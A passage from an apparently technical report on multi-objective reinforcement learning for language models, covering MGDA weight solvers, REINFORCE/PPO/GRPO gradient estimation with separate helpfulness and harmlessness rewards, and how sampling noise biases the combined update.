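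By this measure, the slow convergence in the example is less serious than it looked. The first iteration reaches 72% of the best rate and the second reaches 98%, even though the second barely shortens v. The third falls back to 74% because the move towards helpfulness slows the improvement in harmlessness. The rate is 83% after 19 iterations and 98% again after 20. A program can avoid ending on one of the worse iterations by keeping the weights with the smallest G/‖v‖² found so far. Sener and Koltun, who tested between 2 and 40 tasks, found that the solver typically needed only a modest number of iterations and had a negligible effect on training time, which may be because good directions appear early.

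A larger gap G also lowers the largest safe learning rate. If the weights are exact and each loss's gradient changes by at most C times the distance moved, every loss falls at any learning rate below 2/C. With approximate weights, ‖v‖² − G replaces ‖v‖² in the derivation, which lowers the limit to 2(1 − G/‖v‖²)/C. After the first iteration in the example, G is a third of ‖v‖², so the limit is a third lower than with exact weights.

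Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi use the gap G as the stopping criterion. Sener and Koltun stop when γ is close to zero, which is less reliable. Since γ = G/‖v − g_s‖², a long gradient makes γ small even when the gap is large. At the start of the second iteration in the example, G is still a third of ‖v‖², yet γ is only about 0.015 because the harmlessness gradient is long.

The gap test always fails at a Pareto stationary point. No direction lowers every loss there, so at least one g_i·v is zero or negative, and G is at least ‖v‖². If the solver reaches its iteration limit without passing the test, the point may be stationary, or the limit may be too low. A very small ‖v‖ suggests that the point is nearly stationary, since the exact solution is never longer than v.

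### Solvers that can remove weight

Wolfe proposed away steps in 1970 as a remedy for zig-zagging. At each iteration, the solver also finds, among the objectives with positive weight, the one with the largest g_i·v, and it can move v directly away from that gradient. If the move brings the objective's weight to zero, the objective drops out of the combination. According to Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, Wolfe's original version did not always converge, and Guélat and Marcotte corrected it in 1986.

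The solver makes the away move when this largest g_i·v exceeds ‖v‖² by more than G. With equal weights in the example, the excess is 1.56 for harmlessness and G is 1.44, so the first move is away from harmlessness. A later move away from conciseness reduces its weight to zero. The next move is a line search between the two remaining gradients, and the solver reaches the exact solution within seven moves.

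*Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) describes a pairwise step, which moves weight directly from a bad choice to a good one and leaves the other weights unchanged. In the example, after the plain solver's first iteration, moving weight from conciseness to harmlessness lowers ‖v‖² by 0.0115, about six times as much as a plain step would.

Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved that the error of both methods shrinks geometrically, except on steps cut short because a weight reaches zero. For the away-step method, at least half of the steps count towards the guaranteed rate. For the pairwise method, the bound on the number of shortened steps involves a factorial, which makes the guarantee much weaker, although the method often did better in practice. The guaranteed rate depends on the shape of the convex hull and is slow when the hull is long and thin. For the triangle in the example, the guaranteed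 reduction in error is only about 0.15% per full step, yet the away-step solver finishes within seven moves, so the theory is a poor guide to how long a problem with three rewards will take.

### Exact solvers for a few rewards

Wolfe also devised a method that finds the exact solution in a finite number of steps. It keeps a set of active objectives and finds the shortest weighted average of their gradients, with weights that sum to one but may be negative. This only requires solving linear equations, because at that point g_i·v is the same for every active objective. What happens next depends on the signs of the weights:

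- If all the weights are positive, the method checks the other objectives. Any with g_i·v below ‖v‖² can join the active set, and if there are none, v is the exact solution.
- If some weights are zero or negative, the method moves from the old weights towards the new ones until one of them reaches zero. It drops that objective and solves the equations again.

Suppose the method starts with conciseness alone, the worst choice in the example. It first adds helpfulness, giving each a weight of one half, and then adds harmlessness. The equations for all three gradients give weights of 2 for helpfulness, 1 for harmlessness and −2 for conciseness. The conciseness weight reaches zero a fifth of the way towards these values, so the method drops conciseness. The remaining equations give weights of 10/13 for helpfulness and 3/13 for harmlessness. The inner product for conciseness is then 6/13, which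 is above the ‖v‖² of 4/13, so the method stops.

Sener and Koltun decided against solvers from computational geometry, including Wolfe's, because these typically handle many points in two or three dimensions, whereas deep learning has a few gradients with millions of entries. This objection is weaker for Wolfe's method, which needs only inner products. *Provable Submodular Minimization using Wolfe's Algorithm* (2014) states that a simple implementation takes on the order of k³ + nk² operations each time it solves the equations, for k active points with n entries each. The nk² operations compute the inner products, which M already contains, and the remaining k³ is tiny for a handful of rewards.

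Wolfe's method can be much slower in the worst case. De Loera, Haddock and Rademacher (2017), in *The Minimum Euclidean-Norm Point on a Convex Polytope*, constructed problems on which it takes exponentially many steps if it always adds the shortest eligible vector to the active set first. Disser and Mosis proved the same for Wolfe's original rule, which first adds the vector with the smallest inner product g_i·v. These results matter little when there are few rewards. After each addition to the active set and any removals that follow, v is shorter, so the method never returns to the same set. Four rewards have only 15 non-empty subsets, so the method makes fewer than 15 additions.

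A general quadratic-programming solver can also find the weights, because the minimum-norm problem is a convex quadratic programme with the objective λᵀMλ, one equation and m inequalities. Away from stationary points, a developer can instead look for the shortest vector x that satisfies g_i·x ≥ 1 for every i. This x is the smallest update that lowers every loss by at least one unit to first order, and Disser and Mosis note that it equals v/‖v‖². Lawson and Hanson showed how to turn the search for x into a least-squares problem with non-negative unknowns. On this problem, their algorithm, which SciPy's `nnls` and MATLAB's `lsqnonneg` use, takes essentially the same steps as Wolfe's method.

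With a few rewards, speed is a weak reason to prefer one solver over another, because computing a separate gradient for each reward takes far longer than finding the weights. An exact solver has the advantage near the end of training, when Frank–Wolfe may stop too early to show whether the model has reached a stationary point. Frank–Wolfe is simpler to program and, because it doesn't solve a system of equations, still works when two rewards have nearly identical gradients, which can make those equations numerically unstable.

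## Estimating each reward's gradient from sampled text

The solvers for the weights treat the gradients g_1, g_2 and so on as known, but a program training a language model can only estimate them from sampled responses.

### Why software can't differentiate the reward

In supervised training, software finds the gradient by tracing how a small change in each parameter affects every later calculation, up to the loss. This doesn't work through sampling, because the reward model scores tokens drawn at random from the policy's probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. A tiny change in θ shifts the probabilities slightly but usually leaves the drawn tokens the same, so the reward doesn't change. Occasionally a different token is drawn and the reward jumps, which doesn't give a useful slope either.

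The expected reward does vary smoothly with θ. For one prompt x, the reward loss is

L_i(θ) = −Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r_i(x, y)

where the sum covers every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so no program can add them up.

### The score-function estimator

The way around this is to turn the gradient of the sum into an average over the policy's own responses. By the chain rule, the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Differentiating L_i then gives

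g_i = −Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r_i(x, y) s(y) = −E[ r_i(x, y) s(y) ]

with s(y) = ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x). Statisticians call s(y) the score vector, though it has nothing to do with the scores that reward models give. It points in the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Software can compute it because log π_θ(y|x) is a sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y.

With n sampled responses y_1, …, y_n, the estimate is

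ĝ_i = −(1/n) Σ_j r_i(x, y_j) s(y_j)

Each term has expected value g_i, so the estimate is unbiased for any n. This estimator is known as REINFORCE, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Williams in 1992. The estimator uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from a reward model, a short program or a person.

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Suppose a policy with one parameter θ gives response A with probability σ(θ) and response B otherwise. At θ = 0, both have probability 0.5, and their score vectors are 0.5 and −0.5. If the reward is 10 for A and 9 for B, the true gradient of the loss (the negative expected reward) is −0.25. A single sample gives an estimate of −5 for A or +4.5 for B. These average to −0.25, but each is about 20 times too large in magnitude, and on average half the samples give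 the wrong sign.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces this noise. The average score vector is zero, because Σ_y π_θ(y|x) s(y) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Any b that doesn't depend on the sampled response therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the example, b = 9.5 makes both estimates −0.25.

A good baseline is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues show that it minimises the error among baselines that depend only on the prompt, provided that the squared length of the score vector is uncorrelated with the reward. The true average is unknown, but it can be estimated by averaging the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied this leave-one-out baseline to language models in *Back to Basics*. It adds no bias because the other responses are sampled independently.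 Each reward needs its own baseline, since helpfulness might average 5 on a prompt where harmlessness averages −3.

With this baseline, Zhou and colleagues show, the estimate is the average over all pairs of responses of

−½ (r_i(x, y_j) − r_i(x, y_k)) (s(y_j) − s(y_k))

Each pair of responses pushes the policy towards the one with the higher reward and away from the other. If helpfulness and harmlessness rank a pair in opposite orders, the pair's contributions to the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

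Zhou and colleagues also split the mean squared error of the gradient estimate into three parts. With B prompts and n responses to each, one part shrinks as 1/B, because the prompts are a sample too, and another shrinks as 1/(Bn). A smaller third part, from using a group average in place of the true one, shrinks as 1/(Bn²). For a fixed total number of responses, the best n is therefore neither very small nor very large. In practice, n varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64 responses per question, whereas Fang and colleagues used four for helpfulness and harmlessness and eight for mathematics. The remaining error also distorts the weights that MGDA computes from the gradients.

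### What PPO and GRPO change

The score-function estimator needs fresh responses after every update, and generating text is slow. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the responses come from an older policy, π_old. PPO corrects for this with an importance ratio for each token:

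ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. Training then maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε, because moving its probability further does not improve the objective. While the policy is still π_old, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the same as without clipping.

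PPO estimates advantages with a value model, which predicts the reward from an unfinished response. According to *DeepSeekMath*, this model is typically about as large as the policy. Training on several rewards would require a value estimate for each of them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, needs no value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and sets

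A_ij = ( r_i(x, y_j) − mean_i ) / std_i

where mean_i and std_i are the mean and standard deviation of reward i within the group. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* had no need to keep rewards apart, so its formula has a single reward. The version for MGDA repeats the calculation for each one.

The table compares these steps with the plain estimator.

| Step | Effect on the expected gradient |
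|---|---|
| Baseline from the prompt or the other responses | None |
| Group mean that includes the response itself | Shrinks it by (n − 1)/n, equally for every reward |
| Value predictions in place of the later reward | Bias wherever the predictions are wrong |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Bias: reweights prompts, differently for each reward |
| Division by each response's length | Bias: tokens in short responses count for more |
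| One unclipped ratio for the whole response | None |
| A separate ratio for each token | Bias once the policy has moved |
| Clipping | Bias once ratios leave the permitted range |

The shrinkage from the group mean is harmless for MGDA if every group has the same size. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that multiplying the group-mean advantage by n/(n − 1) recovers the leave-one-out advantage exactly. This factor is the same for all rewards, so it changes the length of v but not its direction or the weights.

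Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger problem. For one prompt, it mostly rescales the gradient, and *SocialRL* (2026) finds that the remaining error shrinks as 1/n. But the scale varies across prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives this variation for a reward that is either 0 or 1. If a fraction p of responses to a prompt succeed, GRPO with large groups follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of the gradient of p, which gives the prompt a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

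The same prompt can get very different weights for two rewards. If 99% of the responses to a prompt are harmless and half are helpful, the prompt counts five times as much in the harmlessness gradient as in the helpfulness gradient. MGDA then finds a direction that improves both transformed objectives, but the plain average of one reward may still fall. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by subtracting the mean and leaving out the division. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Fang and colleagues subtract each reward's group mean but divide both rewards by one common scale, which preserves their relative sizes.

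*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) shows that an importance ratio of whole-response probabilities removes all bias from using old responses, as long as there is no clipping and the advantage doesn't depend on which policy produced the responses. This ratio is the product of the token ratios, so it can become extremely large or small in a long response. Using a separate ratio for each token is more stable, but it doesn't account for how changes in the policy affect the chance of reaching that token.

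These later biases matter more the further the policy moves between batches. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so its ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) compared GRPO's estimator with one that uses no ratios. GRPO's estimator was as good or better while the policy had moved little, but its mean squared error was larger after 16 or more updates.

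Clipping also seems less necessary for language models than for the simulated robots on which PPO was first tested. On seven robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues obtained a normalised score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, where 0 is the score of a random policy. When Ahmadian and colleagues fine-tuned language models, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and removing it made little difference. In the same study, 7-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data earned the most reward with an unbiased estimator, and earned less as value predictions made the estimator more biased and less noisy. Those runs used a single reward. With several rewards, bias that differs between them also changes the angle between their gradients, which is another reason to avoid it.

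### Clipping each reward separately

Clipping depends on the sign of a token's advantage, which can differ between rewards. Suppose a token's ratio has risen to 1.3, above the upper limit of 1.28, and its advantage is +2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. If the program adds the advantages before clipping, the total is +1, so the token is clipped and contributes nothing to the gradient. If the program clips each reward's term separately, the harmlessness term still pushes the token's probability back down.

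With advantages of +1 and −2, the total is −1 and the token isn't clipped. Splitting this gradient between the rewards would give helpfulness a gradient that raises a probability already over its limit. In both cases, deciding whether to clip based on the sum gives at least one reward a gradient that differs from its own clipped gradient.

Fang and colleagues avoid this in ORPG by building a separate clipped objective for each reward:

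J_i(θ) = average over tokens of min( ρ_t A_i, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.28) A_i )

They differentiate each J_i over all trainable parameters before combining the gradients. In this report's notation, the gradient of −J_i is the estimate of g_i. Their code also ignores a token with a negative advantage once its ratio exceeds 3, which prevents very large updates. In the helpfulness and harmlessness runs, each batch of 512 supplies four successive updates, so clipping can take effect from the second update on.

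If two advantages have the same sign, clipping them separately and adding the results gives the same answer as clipping their sum. The methods differ only on the possibly few tokens where the ratio is outside the clipping range and the rewards conflict, meaning their advantages have opposite signs.

### The same responses behind every gradient

Since every reward model scores the same responses, the estimates before the first update on a batch are

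ĝ_i = −(1/n) Σ_j A_ij s_j

where s_j is short for s(y_j). The score vectors are the same for every reward and only the advantages differ. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of several training methods in this form, as coefficients multiplying the same kind of vector.

Let A be the table of advantages, with one row per reward and one column per response, and let K be the table of inner products K_jk = s_j·s_k. Multiplying out ĝ_i·ĝ_j gives the Gram matrix:

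M = A K Aᵀ / n²

K_jk measures how much a small step that makes response j more likely changes the likelihood of response k. If K_jk is positive, response k also becomes more likely. Conflict between rewards therefore depends on how they rank the responses and on how the model's parameters link them. After the first update, the same form holds with tokens in place of responses and with ratios and clipping included in A.

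Very small groups limit the information in M. With two responses to a prompt, subtracting the mean leaves advantages (a, −a) for every reward, so the gradients for that prompt all lie along the same line. If helpfulness and harmlessness prefer different responses, their gradients point in opposite directions, and that prompt alone provides no common descent direction.

Suppose a model with two parameters generates a group of four responses to a prompt that mixes a safe request with a dangerous one. The advantages, in brackets, are the rewards minus their group means of 7 and 5.

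| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers everything | 9 (+2) | 2 (−3) | (−2, 2) |
| 2. Answers only the safe part | 8 (+1) | 6 (+1) | (2, −2) |
| 3. Refuses and explains why | 6 (−1) | 6 (+1) | (−2, −2) |
| 4. Refuses without explanation | 5 (−2) | 6 (+1) | (2, 2) |

The helpfulness gradient is

ĝ_1 = −¼ [ 2(−2, 2) + (2, −2) − (−2, −2) − 2(2, 2) ] = (1, 0)

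and the same calculation for harmlessness gives ĝ_2 = (−2, 2). These are the gradients of the earlier worked example. In K, every diagonal entry is 8, the entries for responses 1 and 2 and for responses 3 and 4 are −8, and the rest are zero. The entries of A K Aᵀ are 16, −32 and 128, and dividing by n² = 16 gives M_11 = 1, M_12 = −2 and M_22 = 8.

The weights are again 10/13 and 3/13, with v = (4/13, 6/13). A step against v changes the log-probability of response j by −η s_j·v, which is −0.31η for the dangerous answer, +0.31η for the partial answer, +1.54η for the explained refusal and −1.54η for the bare refusal. The explained refusal gains most, even though its helpfulness is below average, because its score vector is opposite to that of the bare refusal, the least helpful response.

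*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) includes, as a baseline, a version of MGDA that needs less computation. This version finds the weights from the clipped advantages alone, which in effect replaces K with the identity matrix. The justification is that the length of the combined gradient is at most the length of the combined advantages times a factor that doesn't depend on the weights. But minimising this upper bound may not minimise the gradient's length. In the example, the shortcut gives weights of 10/19 and 9/19, and the resulting step raises the helpfulness loss by 0.42η.

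Computing K requires a separate gradient for every response, so programs that use the exact M compute it from the reward gradients instead.

### Where the KL penalty goes

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy can be added before or after MGDA chooses the weights. Li and colleagues include it in every reward by subtracting β log(π_θ/π_ref) at each token, with β = 0.05, and then build one PPO loss per reward. Their appendix gives the harmlessness version with the opposite sign, which is probably a misprint because it would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) also includes the penalty in every gradient when it runs MGDA with GRPO. ORPG adds it only after the combination.

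Let k be the gradient of the KL divergence. With the penalty inside every loss, MGDA combines the gradients g_i + βk, and since the weights sum to one,

Σ λ_i (g_i + βk) = Σ λ_i g_i + βk

So the penalty counts exactly once in both versions, and only the weights differ. If the penalty is added to each reward's loss, the weights depend on it, and MGDA's guarantee covers each reward loss plus the penalty. The weights and the guarantee involve only the rewards if the penalty is added after MGDA has chosen the weights.

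Neither version ensures that both rewards rise. For the earlier gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 2), with βk = (0, −1), putting the penalty inside gives weights of 8/13 and 5/13 and the update vector (−2/13, −3/13). Both reward losses rise by 2η/13, but the penalty falls by 3η/13, so both penalised losses fall by η/13. Adding the penalty afterwards gives the vector (4/13, −7/13), which lowers the helpfulness loss by 4η/13 and raises the harmlessness loss by 22η/13. The two versions agree at the start of training, because k is zero while the policy still equals the reference.

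Putting the penalty inside the reward makes sense for a developer who regards reward minus penalty as the true objective. It works less well with GRPO, which would divide the penalty by the standard deviation along with the reward, giving each reward a different effective β. *DeepSeekMath* avoids this by adding the penalty directly to the loss, so it doesn't affect the advantages. There is little evidence on which placement trains better models. Fang and colleagues used no penalty for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in mathematics they used a squared log-ratio penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0005.

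### An early pipeline that tunes prompts

In 2024, Jafari and colleagues used MGDA to train a prompt-writing network, an early use of the method with sampled language-model outputs. They trained only this network, which has 3.1 million parameters and sits between the body and the output layer of a small frozen model, distilGPT-2. The two together form the policy. Another frozen model carries out the task, either GPT-2 rewriting modern English in Shakespearean style or flan-T5-small translating German into English.

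Each training step starts with one input sentence. The policy samples eight prompts of five tokens each, and the frozen task model receives each prompt with the sentence and generates 128 outputs. Three rewards then score every output. For the Shakespeare task, they measure whether the output keeps the sentence's meaning, how Shakespearean it sounds and how positive it is. The program computes a separate loss from each reward and passes the three gradients to a Frank–Wolfe solver, which returns a weight for each gradient. It then updates the small network with the weighted gradients.

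The losses come from soft Q-learning, which trains the network's raw outputs to predict future reward, whereas REINFORCE multiplies score vectors by advantages. The three losses still share the same prompts and outputs. Both the prompts and the task model's outputs are sampled, so both add noise. The gradient does not pass through the task model, so the method needs only the text that model generates.

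Training took 12,000 steps and used 100 examples for style transfer and 200 for translation. All runs used RTX A6000 graphics cards and took 20 to 24 hours each. The learned prompts were often unreadable. For example, MGDA learned the prompt "SyriJV SHALL unto Ye", which led GPT-2 to turn "Take your penalty." into "Take thy penalty."

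## How sampling noise distorts the common direction

Sampling noise biases the MGDA update because the weights are a non-linear function of the sampled gradients. Averaging many updates therefore doesn't cancel the errors, as it would with unbiased gradient estimates. Liu and Vicente (2019), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, showed that the update is biased even when the estimate of each separate gradient is unbiased. They say that an earlier convergence proof, in *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* (2018), did not account for this bias and therefore relied on unnatural assumptions.

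### Unbiased gradients, biased direction

Let the true gradients be g_1 = (1, 0.5) for helpfulness and g_2 = (−1, 0.5) for harmlessness. MGDA gives them equal weight, so v = (0, 0.5), and a step of −ηv lowers each loss by 0.25η. Suppose the program computes g_2 exactly but estimates g_1 as either (3, 0.5) or (−1, 0.5), with equal chance. The two estimates average to (1, 0.5), so the estimate is unbiased.

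If the estimate is (3, 0.5), the two-reward formula gives helpfulness a weight of 0.25, and the combined vector is (0, 0.5), which is correct. If the estimate is (−1, 0.5), the two gradients look identical, so the combined vector is (−1, 0.5) whatever the weights. The two combined vectors average to (−0.5, 0.5). The inner product of this average with the true g_1 is −0.25, so the average step raises the helpfulness loss by 0.25η, while the harmlessness loss falls by 0.75η. MGDA compensates for the first error by lowering the helpfulness weight, but it can't correct the second because the estimated gradients show no conflict.

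With hats for sampled quantities, the expected update vector splits into two parts:

E[ Σ λ̂_i ĝ_i ] = Σ E[λ̂_i] g_i + Σ E[ λ̂_i (ĝ_i − g_i) ]

The first part is wrong if the average weights are wrong. The second part is non-zero if a weight is correlated with the error in its own gradient. If the solver splits the weight equally when the estimated gradients are identical, the average weight on helpfulness is 0.375 instead of 0.5, which moves the first entry of the vector from 0 to −0.25. The correlation moves it by another −0.25, because helpfulness gets more weight when its estimated gradient points the wrong way. *Safe and Balanced* (2024), which studies reinforcement learning with several objectives and safety constraints, attributes such methods' failures to converge mainly to this correlation.

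Liu and Vicente measured both the correlation part and the total bias by drawing 10,000 batches of each size from two sets of 3,000 four-dimensional gradients. Both shrank as the batches grew. The total bias was smaller than the correlation part, so the two effects must have partly cancelled in their experiment, whereas they add up in the example above.

Larger batches also help in the example. The table shows the expected update vector when the program averages several independent estimates of g_1 before finding the weights.

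| Estimates averaged | Expected vector | Change in helpfulness loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.50, 0.5) | +0.25η |
| 2 | (−0.25, 0.5) | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.06, 0.5) | −0.19η |
| 8 | (−0.02, 0.5) | −0.23η |
| Exact gradient | (0, 0.5) | −0.25η |

A simple condition tells when a single noisy step is safe. The solver guarantees ĝ_i·v̂ ≥ ‖v̂‖² for the sampled gradients, where v̂ is the vector it finds. If δ_i = ĝ_i − g_i is the error in one gradient, then

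g_i·v̂ ≥ ‖v̂‖² − ‖δ_i‖ ‖v̂‖

To first order, every loss therefore falls as long as each error is shorter than v̂. In the misleading batch above, the error has length 2 and v̂ has length 1.1, so the guarantee fails. Noise is most harmful near a Pareto stationary point, where the true v is short. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* illustrates this with two artificial losses. MGDA reached the Pareto front from every starting point with exact gradients, but ended at dominated points from some of them when Gaussian noise was added to the gradients.

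### Noisier rewards get less weight

Noise also makes a gradient look longer than it is. Multiplying out ‖g_i + δ_i‖² gives a cross term that averages to zero, which leaves

E‖ĝ_i‖² = ‖g_i‖² + τ_i

Here τ_i is the sum of the variances of the entries of ĝ_i, which equals the trace of its covariance matrix. In the example, ‖g_1‖² is 1.25 and τ_1 is 4, so the average measured squared length is 5.25. Replacing M_11 with 5.25 in the two-reward formula lowers the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.25.

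The noise in every entry of a language model's gradient adds to τ_i, and there are billions of entries, so τ_i can be much larger than ‖g_i‖². Suppose both true gradients have length 1 and their inner product is −0.5, so the correct weights are equal. If τ is 100 for helpfulness and 25 for harmlessness, and the two errors are uncorrelated, the average Gram matrix gives helpfulness a weight of only 0.21. Combining the true gradients with these weights gives a step that raises the helpfulness loss by 0.19η. When noise dominates, the weights approach τ_2/(τ_1 + τ_2) and τ_1/(τ_1 + τ_2), which don't depend on the true gradients.

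The errors are usually correlated, because every reward model scores the same responses. In the formula M = A K Aᵀ/n², some terms pair a response with itself. These terms increase the squared length of every gradient. They also increase M_12 if the two rewards' advantages tend to have the same sign. If the signs tend to differ, these terms decrease M_12 and make the rewards look more opposed than they are. In the earlier example with four responses to a partly dangerous request, M_12 was −2. The terms that pair a response with itself contributed −4 and the other terms +2, so a new group of responses might not show the same conflict.

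### When a reward gives no signal

If every response to a prompt gets the same score under one reward, subtracting the group mean leaves advantages of zero. If this happens for every prompt in the batch, the estimated gradient for that reward is zero. Multiple gradient descent then puts all the weight on this gradient, as it does when a reward is at its maximum, so v̂ = 0 and the model doesn't change, even if the batch gives useful gradients for the other rewards.

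Reward models rarely give exact ties, but rewards computed by a short program often do. Suppose such a program gives 1 for a harmless response and 0 otherwise, and 99.9% of responses pass. About 60% of batches of 512 responses then contain no failures, which makes their updates zero. At a pass rate of 99%, only 0.6% of batches contain no failures. A batch with a single failure gives only a weak harmlessness gradient, and v̂ is never longer than the shortest gradient, so the update may still be tiny.

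A reward's gradient estimate can be zero even when the reward is below its maximum, since a larger batch might have contained a failure. Leaving the reward out of the minimum-norm problem for that batch lets training continue, but nothing then prevents the step from making the model less harmless. Putting the KL penalty inside every loss doesn't solve the problem either, because the reward without signal then contributes only the penalty's gradient. If that gradient is small, the update may do little except pull the policy back towards the reference.

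### Growing the batch

Liu and Vicente keep the usual MGDA update, θ ← θ − η_k v̂ at step k, and reduce the noise by increasing the batch size. The expected error in each gradient must shrink at least in proportion to the learning rate η_k. This error is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size. If the learning rate falls as 1/√k, the batch size must therefore grow at least in proportion to k.

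Liu and Vicente proved that a weighted gap between the losses and those of a comparison point shrinks as 1/√k for convex losses and as 1/k for strongly convex losses. These are the usual rates for stochastic gradient descent on one loss. They also assumed that the parameters stay in a bounded region and that any change in the weights is at most proportional to the change in the gradients.

The assumption about the weights does not hold in general. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (1.001, 0), all the weight goes on the first, because it is shorter. If the second is (0.999, 0) instead, all the weight moves to it. The vector v barely changes here, which suggests basing a proof on v instead of the weights. Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) did this in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*. They proved that v is continuous, with a bound on its change that grows with the square root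 of the gradient error. For gradients of length 1 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.2.

Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, obtained a much better rate by using only the length of v. This length changes by no more than the total error in the gradients, even where the direction changes sharply. The first version of the argument came from ChatGPT 5.4, while Chen was preparing solutions for a graduate course. If the batch at step t contains at least bt samples, the average of ‖v‖² over T steps is at most

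8Δ/(ηT) + (4 + 2m) σ² (1 + log T)/(bT)

Here m is the number of objectives, σ² bounds the variance of a single-sample gradient, and Δ is the most that any one loss can still fall. The learning rate η is constant, and the losses don't have to be convex. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound shrinks as 1/T, whereas the earlier analysis gave 1/T^(1/4).

That rate is measured in steps, and later steps use more samples. T steps use about bT²/2 samples, so for N samples in total the bound shrinks as 1/√N, which methods with a fixed batch size also achieve. For a language model, a run that starts with 512 responses and adds 512 at each step needs 512,000 responses at step 1,000 and about 256 million over the whole run. A fixed batch of 512 would need 512,000 over the whole run. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* argues that growing batches may be infeasible in reinforcement learning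 for this reason.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) also uses growing batches. According to Chen, the method tests whether the direction varies smoothly with the gradients and falls back to a fixed weighted sum when it doesn't.

### Averaging over past batches

A program can also reduce the noise without generating more text, by averaging over earlier steps. CR-MOGM, from *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond* (2022), averages the weights. With a memory parameter a between 0 and 1, the update has the form

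λ̄ ← a λ̄ + (1 − a) λ̂

θ ← θ − η Σ λ̄_i ĝ_i

When a is close to 1, the weights hardly depend on the current batch, so they are nearly uncorrelated with the errors in its gradients. This removes the part of the bias that comes from the correlation, but not the part that comes from error in the average weights. In the two-gradient example, the averaged weight on helpfulness settles near 0.375, so the expected vector is (−0.25, 0.5) and the helpfulness loss neither rises nor falls. The version Chen describes takes one small gradient step on the weights per batch instead of solving for them exactly.

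CR-MOGM converges to Pareto stationary points for non-convex losses with a fixed batch size if the loss values stay bounded, which is a mild condition for rewards with a fixed range. It stores only a few extra numbers and needs no extra responses. Published convergence rates for it differ. Chen lists 1/T^(1/4) for ‖v‖², whereas *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (Xiao, Ban and Ji, 2023) lists a sample requirement equivalent to 1/√T.

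MoCo, the method in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, averages the gradients themselves. It keeps a running estimate y_i for each reward, and each step makes three updates:

y_i ← y_i − b (y_i − ĝ_i)

λ ← Π( λ − κ (YᵀY + ζI) λ )

θ ← θ − η Σ λ_i y_i

The fraction b sets how quickly old batches lose influence. The program also caps the length of each y_i. YᵀY is the Gram matrix of the running estimates, κ is a learning rate for the weights, and ζ is a small constant that makes the best weights unique. Π projects the weights onto the nearest valid weights.

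In the two-gradient example, the first entry of ĝ_1 has a standard deviation of 2. With b = 0.1 and a model that isn't changing, the same entry of y_1 has a standard deviation of about 0.46 around its mean of 1, so it rarely becomes negative, the point at which the distortion starts. Tracking also helps when a reward gives no signal, because one zero estimate shrinks y_i by only 10%. But y_i mixes in gradients from older policies, so b has to be large enough for y_i to keep up as the model changes.

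If the losses and their gradients change smoothly but the loss values may be unbounded, MoCo's proven bound on ‖v‖² after T steps shrinks as 1/T^(1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many steps. With bounded loss values and a stricter limit on the bias of the gradient estimates, the bound shrinks as 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues object that the analysis requires the number of steps to grow with the tenth power of the number of objectives. Chen proved the 1/√T rate without assuming bounded loss values, for a version that solves the minimum-norm problem exactly at each step.

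MoCo needs no extra responses, but it stores one vector as long as the model's gradient for each reward. Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization*, reduce this to a single vector by averaging the combined gradient. Their method chooses each step from the average before the current batch is added, so the direction is uncorrelated with that batch's noise. They proved that if the gradients are bounded, the average length of the combined gradient shrinks as 1/T^(1/4). This is comparable to the 1/√T rate of the other methods, which is for the squared length.

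### Independent batches

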